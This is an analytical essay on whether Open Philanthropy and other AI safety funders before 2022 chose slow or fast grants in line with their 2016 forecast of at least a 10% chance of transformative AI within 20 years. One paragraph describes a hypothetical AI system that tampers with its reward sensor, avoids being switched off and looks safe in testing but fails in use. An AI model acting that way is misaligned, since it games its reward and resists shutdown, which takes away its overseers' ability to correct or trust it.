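# Near-term AI probabilities and slow-paying grants: AI safety funders before 2022

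## How the possible arrival dates of AI bear on what to fund

In the mid-2010s a few philanthropists began to fund AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. In 2016 the largest of these funders, Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years, by 2036. In 2018 it recommended about $1,245,000 over five years to support seven doctoral students in machine learning. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2018 finishes in 2023, and then usually needs several more years to build a research group or gain influence over how a company or government handles AI. Did such a grant fit the forecast, or did it mainly suit a world in which transformative AI was many decades away?

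The same question applies to four funders. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It dates its work on AI safety to 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with powerful technologies, ran a research competition in 2015. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave through several channels, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019 with about $2 million from his earlier donations and asks independent assessors to recommend grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donors' money with volunteer managers, worked on a smaller scale and spent $1.4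 million in all of 2020, according to its *May 2021* payout report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021).

### The terms of the question

"Transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's own term. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation at the time, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a fuller definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at a similar cost. Or it could drive the transition itself, as surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre.

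Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the phrase pictured something much smaller than Open Philanthropy meant, on the scale of the "fourth industrial revolution". His charts of six measures of human well-being and empowerment show that the original industrial revolution had a far larger effect than the Black Death or either world war. Stakes of that size explain why even a one-in-ten chance of transformative AI could influence grants.

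A person's *timeline* is the probability they assign to transformative AI arriving by each future year, and their *median date* is the year by which that probability reaches 50%. The *near scenario* is arrival within 20 years of the forecast, or by 2036 for a forecast made in 2016.

A grant's *payoff lag* is the time between the grant and when its results can affect how people build or govern AI. A *fast grant* has a lag of a few years, and a *slow grant* has a lag of about ten years or more. Grants for training students or starting an academic centre are often slow. The lag can vary a good deal within one programme. Among the seven fellows of 2018, Noam Brown had already created Libratus, the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker, while Michael Janner had not yet started at Berkeley.

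*Leverage* is how much a given amount of money changes the outcome in one scenario compared with another. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026) uses the word for a strategy's expected impact if a particular timeline comes true, separate from that timeline's probability. A funder has to multiply the two. *Tractability* is how much progress extra work on a problem is likely to make.

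The last term is *absorptive capacity*, the amount of money a field can use well at a given time with the people, organisations and ideas it has. In 2026, EA Funds expected a large inflow of donations from AI fortunes and said the field had too few organisations that could absorb money by hiring people and running projects.

### Why a median date does not settle what to fund

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a July 2014 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, made a careful early case for patient work. Ord asked when an hour of work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. One effect, which he called nearsightedness, favours waiting. People see distant threats poorly, so someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may learn afterwards that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.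 Ord thought nearsightedness could plausibly make specific research worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth if done later.

Other effects favour an early start. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. Education is useful for longer if a person gets it young. Growth compounds, and Ord suggested that an hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has serial depth, meaning one stage must finish before the next can begin, though Ord was least certain about how much this mattered. He therefore recommended spending the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most specialist research to the decades after. He thought early research was worth doing mainly where it helped with those three, for instance by giving the subject academic credibility.

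A doctoral fellowship does well by this standard, since it produces a trained person who can turn to whatever problem later proves important. But the argument depends heavily on its dates. Ord took them from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. He concluded that about 25 to 35 years remained before most of the risk. The surveyors had also asked for the year of a 10% chance, and Karnofsky reported that the leading researchers' median answer was 2024, ten years after Ord's essay. If AI had come that early, Ord's recruits would not have had decades in which to do their specialist work.

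Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10% chance that AI arrives within 20 years does not determine a median arrival date. Two people who accept it could have medians of 2040 and 2090, and they should probably fund different things.

Ord later made the general point himself in *Broad Timelines*, an essay of March 2026. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is a prominent believer in early dates, and his single most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Anyone who plans only for the middle of such a range gives up the chance to hedge against an early arrival and to use the extra time if AI comes late. Ord lists completing a PhD and founding a research field among the things that can bring large benefits,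 but only after several years.

The 2014 essay gave no way to weigh an unlikely early arrival of AI against a likelier late one. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, provided one by comparing the safety problem if AI comes within 20 years with the problem if it comes in 20 to 70 years. One more unit of effort makes a larger difference if AI comes soon, because only the people already working on the problem can help. By the later dates, many more people will have worked on it, in a richer world.

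The model puts this in numbers. The value of an extra unit of work on a problem is the probability of facing that problem times the chance that the extra unit solves it. When nobody knows how hard a problem is to within several powers of ten, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources spent on it. One extra unit then adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is everything that people will have spent before they need the answer. With p for the probability of each case and n for how relevant present work will turn out to be, the comparison becomes:

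value of soon work ÷ value of later work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from researchers at the institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, by these estimates, they make an extra unit of work on the unlikely early case worth about 3.3 times as much as one on the likely late case.

A second model favours work on the later problem. It assumes that work done now attracts more work, exponentially and without limit, until the answer is needed, so an early boost is worth the same whenever that date falls. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, and the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives about 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt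 chose the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them.

Open Philanthropy's figure, a 10% chance of arrival within 20 years, can be put into the same formulas. If the remaining 90% all falls in the later period, the first ratio is 0.11 instead of 0.22. The direct model then favours soon work by about 1.7 to 1, and the growth model favours later work by 3 to 1. Work on the near scenario can therefore still be worth funding when its probability is low, depending on how strongly early work leads to more work.

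These inputs were very uncertain. Five people supplied most of the ratios without discussing them first, and their guesses for r(L)/r(S) ranged from 1.4 to 30. Taking the lowest answer to every question would make work aimed at AI arriving soon worth about an eighth as much as work aimed at later arrival, and taking the highest would make it worth about 150 times as much. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two kinds of work are of broadly similar value, that a portfolio of separate efforts makes sense, and that there is a weak case for shifting towards the early scenario. The report also gives a social reason why people neglect that scenario. AI probably won't come soon, and someone who spent twenty years preparing for an early arrival will then seem to have wasted them.

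Both models treat arrival as the deadline. In October 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the deadline can come years sooner, when people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. Kokotajlo gave three examples. A laboratory might have a superhuman system that nobody knows how to align, with rivals close behind and too little time to persuade them of the danger. Weaker systems might already earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Or AI tools for persuasion might have made public debate so tribal that no government or company would listen to a warning. In the first example, people lose their influence after the superhuman system exists but before anyone deploys it. In the other two, they could lose it even earlier, while AI is still too weak to meet Karnofsky's definition.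 Muehlhauser similarly read the 2016 forecast as a claim about when an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution might be more or less locked in, not necessarily about when people would feel it.

Kokotajlo allowed that influence might decline over several years instead of ending on one day. It probably also ends at different times for different kinds of work. A technical result, for example, could still help a laboratory long after the chance to build a political coalition has gone. For a funder, this means a grant has to produce results sooner than the timeline suggests. Kokotajlo applied the same reasoning to careers, where plans that take a long time to work may do so too late.

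### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented figures shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a dollar is worth 5 in the near scenario and 1 in later worlds. (This factor of 5 lies between the 15 and 3 that Cotton-Barratt's median estimates imply in the direct and growth models, setting probabilities aside.) Suppose also that, within the near scenario, AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the 20 years. A fast grant produces results almost at once. A slow grant produces them after 10 years, which is too late in half of the near worlds.

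If the near scenario has a 10% probability, the fast grant scores 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for that scenario and 0.9 for the later worlds, or 1.4 in all. The slow grant scores lower, with 0.25 and 0.9, or 1.15 in all.

That comparison overstates the fast grant's value, because work that fits today's systems tends to lose relevance, as Ord's point about nearsightedness implies. If fast work keeps only half its value in worlds where AI arrives later, the fast grant's score drops to 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the slow grant scores higher. If the probability of near-term AI is 40%, the fast grant again scores much higher, even with the same loss of relevance.

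| Chance of the near scenario | Value fast work keeps in later worlds | Fast grant | Slow grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | all | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 10% | half | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| about 17% | half | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 40% | half | 2.3 | 1.6 |

If half the value is lost, the two grants tie at a near probability of one in six. A forecast of "at least 10%" allows probabilities above and below that. At exactly 10%, the near scenario would need more than nine times the leverage of the later worlds for the fast grant to come out ahead. A grant that did nothing in the near scenario would still score 0.9, only slightly below the fast grant's 0.95. On these figures, a funder who put the near probability at 10% would lose very little by neglecting the near scenario almost entirely.

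Kokotajlo's argument changes the grants' scores but not their ranking. If influence ends five years before AI arrives, the slow grant's value in the near scenario falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The fast grant also loses 0.125, because nobody can help in worlds where AI arrives within five years.

Several of the assumptions could easily be wrong. AI may be more likely to arrive in the second decade than in the first, which would favor slow grants. The factor of five is also disputable. Forethought compared scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and concluded that money probably has more leverage over the risk of an AI takeover in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. When time is very short, skilled people are scarce, and a field cannot usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars before it has had time to train them. At the time of writing, the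 three dates were about 2, 10 and 20 years away, so all of them would fall within Open Philanthropy's 2016 near scenario. Forethought's finding therefore does little to reduce the importance of the near scenario as a whole, but it does suggest that money matters most around the middle of the 20 years, when a grant that takes ten years to produce results may or may not do so in time.

The example also leaves out the possibility of a warning. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, an essay on how global health donors should divide their money between fast and slow projects, includes a chance that donors learn of AI's arrival a year ahead and move all their money into fast projects. An AI safety funder who counted on such a warning could put more money into slow grants until then, provided that the field could absorb the rest when the warning came.

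### Three tests of a mismatch

A 10% forecast is compatible with either kind of grant, so the forecast and a list of slow grants are not enough to show that a funder acted against its stated beliefs, but three further tests can show this.

One test is whether the near scenario changed how much the funder spent, and on what. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that AI would probably have been a focus area without the 10% view, but that the view was important for giving it such high priority. That bears on the size of the budget, but a funder can spend more because of a forecast and still choose the same grants as someone who expected AI in 2080. Since the best fast-paying grants can be funded first, even a funder who thinks the typical slow-paying grant is better should usually make some fast-paying ones, and a portfolio with almost nothing aimed at the near scenario would need explaining. It is also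 unclear whose beliefs to test. Karnofsky gave the 10% in the first person singular, and in 2024 Open Philanthropy stated that it had no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff often disagreed, so the published number is only indirect evidence of what any one grantmaker believed.

It also matters whether the grants could produce results before influence runs out. Ten years need not be too long. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about a decade before writing *Broad Timelines*, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance. By 2026 the field had hundreds of practitioners whom many governments wanted to consult, so it had grown well within the 20 years. But Ord chose this example while arguing for long-term work, and a fair test would also have to count the fellowships and centres that achieved little.

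The remaining test is whether better fast grants were available. The calculation assumes that funders could choose between fast and slow grants, but a funder in 2016 or 2018 may have found few fast projects worth funding. In that case, training people was the way to create some. The Future of Life Institute chose its 37 teams from almost 300 proposals, and Open Philanthropy picked its seven fellows from more than 180 applicants. Many people wanted the money, but we can't tell from these totals how many of those turned away had useful work that they could have finished within a few years.

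## The 2016 forecast and the case for patient funding

Open Philanthropy funded AI safety research before it published any forecast of its own. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short investigation that GiveWell first published in August 2015, explains its early reasoning. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had created Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The field was tiny, and its two established groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

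In its investigation, Open Philanthropy judged that the largest risks were probably a couple of decades away or more. Other people might therefore do the most important work later, when the dangers were closer and easier to understand, and make an early funder's efforts redundant. But AI might also come sooner, and many researchers in a recent survey had given a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs within ten years. If a mature research effort had to exist years before advanced AI did, somebody would need to start supporting it early. Open Philanthropy left open whether a philanthropist could help by funding PhD, postdoctoral and fellowship programmes. The idea of slow grants is therefore older than the 2016 forecast, and it first appeared alongside a guess that the main danger was decades off.

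The first large grant was $1,186,000 towards the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. Musk's contribution was capped at $6 million, and after reading the first applications, Open Philanthropy came to believe that good proposals would go unfunded. The projects ran for one to three years, short enough to count as fast grants, but Open Philanthropy valued the round largely as field-building because it was the first to explicitly invite mainstream academics to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy didn't expect to be able to judge confidently how well the projects were succeeding, since their full benefits lay in the field's long-term development.

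Open Philanthropy's review two years later, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), supported this. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding before the extra money came. Six had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried that some applicants would label work they were going to do anyway as "safety". Howie Lempel, the programme officer who handled the grant, thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

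### How Karnofsky reached 10%

On 6 May 2016 Open Philanthropy published two posts by Karnofsky, one on when transformative AI might arrive and the other on why a philanthropist should act on it. In the first, he wrote that the chance of arrival within 20 years was at least 10% "with moderate robustness" and at least 1% "with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough possible investigation would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%. He did not say how far above 10% the true figure might be, or how the remaining probability was spread over later decades.

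The best available survey of expert opinion was the one Ord had used in 2014, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they asked 549 people in four groups when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a system able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Just under a third replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that the largest group of respondents, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and that only 29 were leading experts. Most of this objection does not apply to Karnofsky, who relied only on those 29, drawn from a list of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the forecasting evidence for Open Philanthropy, had identified this group as the only one in any survey that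 consisted of AI scientists, was not dominated by enthusiasts and had been selected objectively.

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median date, 29 leading researchers | Mean date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

The means are later because a few respondents chose very distant years, and nobody could offset them by choosing a year in the past. In both columns, the 10% date falls before 2036. Drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives about a 28% chance by 2036 using the medians and about a 12% chance using the means. "At least 10%" was therefore a cautious reading of the survey, especially because Karnofsky considered high-level machine intelligence mostly a stricter standard than transformative AI.

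He still gave the survey little weight. His main complaint was that people had probably answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. He also suspected that enthusiasts were more willing to reply, which would make the dates too early. Müller and Bostrom had tried to check for this by pressing 17 of the leading researchers who had not replied. Two then replied, and both expected earlier dates than the rest of the group, but two answers are too few to settle much. The dates could also be too late, for example if respondents had projected forward from decades in which AI had far less money and far fewer researchers than it had by 2016.

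Trends in computing power were no better as a guide. The estimates Muehlhauser listed for when an affordable computer would match the brain's processing power ranged from "already" to 2087, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. His own 70% confidence interval for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence was 10 to 120 years.

Karnofsky gave the most weight to a long series of conversations with three friends who were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy: Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were early in their careers, and he considered them to be at the cutting edge of the field. They and three other young researchers were drawing up a list of "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people can do but nobody had yet reproduced in a machine.

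The list was a way to approach the larger question of how many separate discoveries transformative AI would take. It would take a very large number if each human skill needs its own specialised algorithm, but might take only a few if general methods can cover most skills. Recent progress in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, made the second possibility easier to believe. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Deep learning had also improved speech recognition and helped a program beat one of the world's top Go players. Karnofsky saw a "live possibility" that deep learning plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality would be enough.

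The list of open problems was not clearly long. Many of the problems might share solutions, and none obviously required decades of trial and error. The combined views of the people who worked on it pointed to at least a 10% chance within 20 years. Karnofsky contrasted this with meat grown from stem cells, where he could name several slow steps, including experiments and regulatory approval, and which he gave at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. He therefore did not assign a 10% chance to everything he couldn't rule out, and he said that a longer list, or lower estimates from his advisers, could have led him to a much lower figure.

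Outsiders could check very little of this because the conversations were undocumented and the list was unpublished. Karnofsky conceded that three friends were not a representative sample, and he did not expect the post to be highly convincing. Open Philanthropy also discussed its views with researchers it knew less well. It requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time of the posts. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few likely sceptics declined to talk, and most of the researchers who did talk had not thought much about the risks. The 10% was a careful judgement by a small circle, with some loose outside support from the survey.

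### An urgent window for slow work

The second post, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, explains what the forecast changed. Open Philanthropy judged causes by how important, neglected and tractable they were. Karnofsky thought transformative AI was more important than the US policy issues he had considered, even with a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years, because its stakes were so much higher. In both posts he said AI would have ranked lower without that chance.

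Karnofsky described AI as a larger bet than any other focus area in 2016, but mainly in terms of senior staff time. He wasn't sure he would find very large grants to make that year.

In the same post he wrote that a philanthropist should, in a sense, consider a 20-year window "urgent", because supporting the growth of fields and institutions is "necessarily slow". In many past cases, he wrote, philanthropy took a very long time to pay off, especially when it helped organisations, fields and research to grow gradually. If a field takes 15 years to mature and the world may need it within 20, a funder has at most five years to get started. A funder who accepts this reasoning should start soon but need not prefer projects that finish quickly.

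But an early start is not enough for much of the window. A field that began in 2016 and took 15 years to mature would be ready in 2031. It would help if AI arrived in the last five years of the near scenario, but it would be too late if AI arrived in the first fifteen. Karnofsky didn't divide his 10% among the years or estimate how long an AI safety field would take to grow. His argument against putting off slow work is good, but it doesn't show that slow work was better than fast work.

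Karnofsky's confidence in slow work came largely from history. He saw ample precedent for backing groups for their leadership and mission without asking for immediate results, and Open Philanthropy already favoured this approach in immigration policy and macroeconomic policy. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he used to distrust any project without a feedback loop, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. Reading about the history of philanthropy, he found many people who seemed to have had a large effect mainly through reasoning and foresight. He allowed for survivorship bias, since successes are easier to find in the record than failures, but still thought such cases were common enough to be worth imitating.

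The precedents fit AI less well than they fit his other causes. An immigration reform movement that takes ten years longer than planned can still do most of its good, because a country will probably still need a sensible immigration policy in 2040, but an AI safety field that matures ten years late may have missed the event it was meant to prepare for. The closest precedents would have been cases of philanthropists helping technical fields grow, and Open Philanthropy was still looking for those in May 2016.

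Karnofsky's other reason was that nobody could be sure when transformative AI would come or what form it would take. He therefore preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios to work that depended on a precise prediction. His main example was getting more people to think about the risks, especially people with strong technical backgrounds. Daniel Dewey, who became the programme officer for AI risk, later said much the same in *Potential risks from advanced AI*. He described the "basic plan" as building up the relevant fields in quality and size, partly because it is so hard to get feedback on whether any particular intervention is helping.

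Training people is a good way to prepare for surprises about what AI will look like, since they can change subject, but it helps little if advanced AI arrives early. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2018 could be useful in almost any scenario by 2035, but in rather few by 2022.

### Few ready grants and too few staff

Karnofsky also saw few "shovel-ready" AI grants, meaning ones that staff could investigate and recommend without much work, and this limited quick spending. He normally preferred causes with plenty of such grants, because Open Philanthropy was limited more by staff capacity than by money. He made an exception for AI because he hoped that a year of senior staff time would lead to much better grants later, and he planned to formally review progress after about a year.

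"Shovel-ready" describes how much work the funder has to do before making a grant, and the payoff lag begins afterwards. This is therefore not a claim that few fast-paying grants existed. A donation to an existing institute can be ready to make and still take fifteen years to have an effect, while a two-year experiment on current AI systems might first require months of searching for the right team. Karnofsky also believed that some existing organisations had substantial room for more funding.

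However, a shortage of staff affects which grants look attractive. Investigating one large organisation can settle several years of spending, as when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI. Small projects use far more staff time per dollar. Lempel's doubts about the Future of Life Institute round, which split its money among dozens of teams, are slight evidence for this. An understaffed funder might pass over short projects even if it thought AI was likely to arrive soon.

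Advocacy for new AI rules might have produced results within a few years, but it was unattractive for a separate reason. Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. He worried that people paid to talk about misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible, which would make premature rules more likely. On this view, even a funder who expected transformative AI by 2026 would have had doubts about paying for such advocacy. Karnofsky was more interested in institutions that could give credible public analysis of whether and when regulation made sense, even if their answer for the foreseeable future was no.

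### The objection that early research would be irrelevant

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation about the cause. He had put significant weight on the argument that the important methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that any technical work done so early would very probably be useless. If that were right, a funder could do little except wait or train people to do the real work later.

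The near scenario was one of two reasons he gave for changing his mind. The objection is much weaker if AI arrives within 20 years, because methods have less time to change. It is weaker still if deep learning and a few further breakthroughs are enough, as he had suggested in the first post they might be, because the systems of 2036 would then have much in common with those of 2016. Even if near-term AI was unlikely, early research could be worthwhile for that scenario alone, provided the stakes there were high enough. The Oxford researchers whom Cotton-Barratt had questioned in 2015 tended toward the same view.

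Karnofsky's second reason was that conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him there was a substantial amount of work worth doing, however far away transformative AI was. He gave an example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to behave in whatever way earns it the most reward. DeepMind's Atari player received the game score as its reward and became very good at many of the games. A much more capable system with access to the real world could instead tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, fix the reading at its maximum and then avoid being switched off. This behaviour might not emerge until the system was quite sophisticated, so the system could look safe in testing and fail in use. Researchers could already work on designs that would pursue the real goal instead of the sensor reading.

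This is the closest the two posts come to tying the forecast to a type of grant. If research on current methods stays mostly relevant when AI comes soon but not when it comes late, then a 10% chance of the near scenario is a reason to fund more of it. But Karnofsky also thought that the concrete technical problems in this research would help build a community of people who would eventually work on the longer-term risks, and that such a community would be hard to build without them. A grant for work on reward tampering could therefore be a bet on AI in 2026 or a way to recruit people for 2046, and we can't tell which from its title alone.

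### Dividing the money

The second post lists what Open Philanthropy expected to fund: shovel-ready grants to existing groups, technical research through academic centres, calls for proposals and individual researchers, independent analysis of policy, and "pipeline building" such as fellowships. Some of these are fast and some slow. Karnofsky gave no shares or amounts, set no date by which the work should produce results, and did not say which items he would cut if the probability of near-term AI rose or fell. A funder could have adopted the same list with a median date of either 2040 or 2090.

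Karnofsky's forecast was not enough to decide how to divide money between fast and slow grants. In one version of the previous section's invented example, the two did equally well at a near-term probability of about 17%. "At least 10%" is compatible with probabilities on either side of that, including the 12% by 2036 implied by the survey's means and the 28% implied by its medians. Karnofsky also made no estimate of leverage, and without one he could not have worked out how much to spend on fast grants, even from an exact probability.

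The posts show that the near scenario raised the priority of AI among Open Philanthropy's causes. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in December 2025, one commenter cited Karnofsky's remark about priority as clear evidence that the wish to target AI within 20 years strongly affected the grantmaking strategy. The remark doesn't support that conclusion, because it is about how AI ranked against other causes, not which AI grants to make. Karnofsky gave more relevant evidence in the same thread, where he recalled spending significant time between 2016 and 2022 on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had 10, 5 or 3 years left. But neither post of May 2016 contains such a plan, and in the review that informed them Muehlhauser confidently predicted that high-level machine intelligence would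 not arrive within ten years.

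## What the grants of 2015 to 2020 paid for and when they could pay off

Open Philanthropy published a page for each of its main grants with the amount and usually some of the reasons, so we can compare what it paid for with what it wrote in 2016. The fifteen AI safety grants counted here, made from 2015 to 2020, total about $117.5 million. They include the best-known recipients but not every grant. The gaps seem to be small for 2017. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put that year's AI grants at about $40 million, and the four counted here total $38.1 million. The main omissions that year are grants to two university labs, at Berkeley and Stanford. Coverage of the other years is less certain.

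### The grants and their estimated payoff lags

Karnofsky expected most Open Philanthropy grants, across all causes, to take several years to have a noticeable effect, if they had any. Open Philanthropy didn't publish a lag for each grant, so the estimates below simply add preparation time to influence time.

Preparation is the time before the funded people can do the work. It is zero for an existing team and two years for a new organisation, plus five more years if the grant works mainly by training doctoral students. Influence is the time before that work could affect how people build or govern AI. Under the rule, it is one to three years for work inside an AI company or for a single project of that length, five years for other academic or policy work, and ten or more for theory remote from current AI systems.

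| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1,186,000 | Research competition, projects of one to three years | 1–3 years |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2016 | $500,000 | General support, despite doubts about its research | 10+ years |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over 5 years | Launch of an academic centre | about 12 years |
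| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | Reserves and junior staff | about 5 years |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 over 3 years | Partnership, with a board seat | 1–3 years |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | July 2017 | $2,400,000 over 4 years | Technical safety research | about 5 years |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 over 3 years | General support | 10+ years |
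| AI Fellowship, 2018 class | May 2018 | about $1,245,000 over 5 years | Seven doctoral students | about 10 years |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | January 2019 | $55,000,000 over 5 years | Launch of a policy think tank | about 7 years |
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2,652,500 over 2 years | General support | 10+ years |
| AI Fellowship, 2019 class | 2019 | $2,325,000 | Doctoral students | about 10 years |
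| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2019 | $200,000 over 2 years | Graduate students and postdocs | about 10 years |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 2019 | $705,000 over 2 years | Help for the Center for Human-Compatible AI | about 10 years |
| MIRI | 2020 | $7,703,750 over 2 years | General support | 10+ years |
| AI Fellowship, 2020 class | 2020 | $2,300,000 | Ten doctoral students | about 10 years |

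The rule allows five years for a doctorate, which matches the length of the fellowship grants. Everything else in the rule is a guess, though some of the guesses hardly matter because the sums are small. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute planned to put £1 million of its £1.62 million into reserves, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), and money in reserve has no payoff lag until somebody spends it. The Montreal grant went to existing labs, with $1.6 million for Yoshua Bengio's group and $800,000 for two professors at McGill (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Five years is a rough guess at how long research from such labs might take to change what AI companies do.

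### How the shares depend on two grants

Ten of the 15 grants are slow, three fall in between and two are fast. But the slow grants received only 23% of the money, while the fast grants received 27% and the grants in between received 51% (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding).

OpenAI and CSET together received 72% of the money, so a different view of either one changes the result a great deal:

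| Treatment of the two largest grants | Fast | In between | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated above | 27% | 51% | 23% |
| CSET counted as fast | 73% | 4% | 23% |
| CSET counted as slow | 27% | 4% | 70% |
| OpenAI counted as slow | 1% | 51% | 48% |
| Both counted as slow | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| OpenAI left out | 1% | 68% | 31% |
| CSET left out | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| Both left out | 4% | 14% | 83% |

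Depending on how we treat two grants, slow grants made up 67% to 80% of the number of grants and 23% to 95% of the money. The figures therefore support the claim that most of Open Philanthropy's grants were slow, but they support the claim that it spent most of its money on slow grants only if CSET was slow too.

It is hard to say how soon the CSET grant could produce results, but Open Philanthropy's reasoning suggests it would take a long time. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* page justifies the grant by the value of giving policymakers good advice "over the long run", and one of the centre's goals was to train staff and students for policy jobs. Open Philanthropy explained the size of the grant partly by the long commitment that a new centre needs. It also worried that the grant might be premature, since the risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood.

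CSET, however, started with people officials already knew. Its director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and other founding staff came from the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. CSET later reported that it had grown to more than 50 full-time staff and produced more than 120 reports "in a relatively short time". Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists CSET as an example of training and advice for governments and companies, and puts scholarships and career advice under field-building. Still, reports don't necessarily change policy, and the claim that CSET helped shape policy comes from CSET itself. The seven-year estimate could be off by several years in either direction.

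The doctoral fellowships are probably the easiest grants to criticise as too slow, but the three classes together cost $5.87 million, or 5% of the total, which is too little to support the claim that slow projects took most of the money. Even without the fellowships, ten-year projects would account for 18% of the money on the first set of estimates.

### The OpenAI partnership

The OpenAI grant is very hard to explain if Open Philanthropy ignored its own forecast when it chose grants. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was then a non-profit that worked mostly on making AI more capable. It had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another board member. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought that general support would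 probably do some good on its own, but expected most of the benefit from the partnership.

Open Philanthropy also gave the near scenario as a reason for the size of the grant, its largest for AI up to that point. It argued that AI safety would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived within 20 years or sooner, and that OpenAI would then be fairly likely to have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also expected the grant to have an effect quickly, since a board member can argue for a safety team or a different publication policy within months, without waiting for anyone to finish a doctorate. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years. The first question would be whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought.

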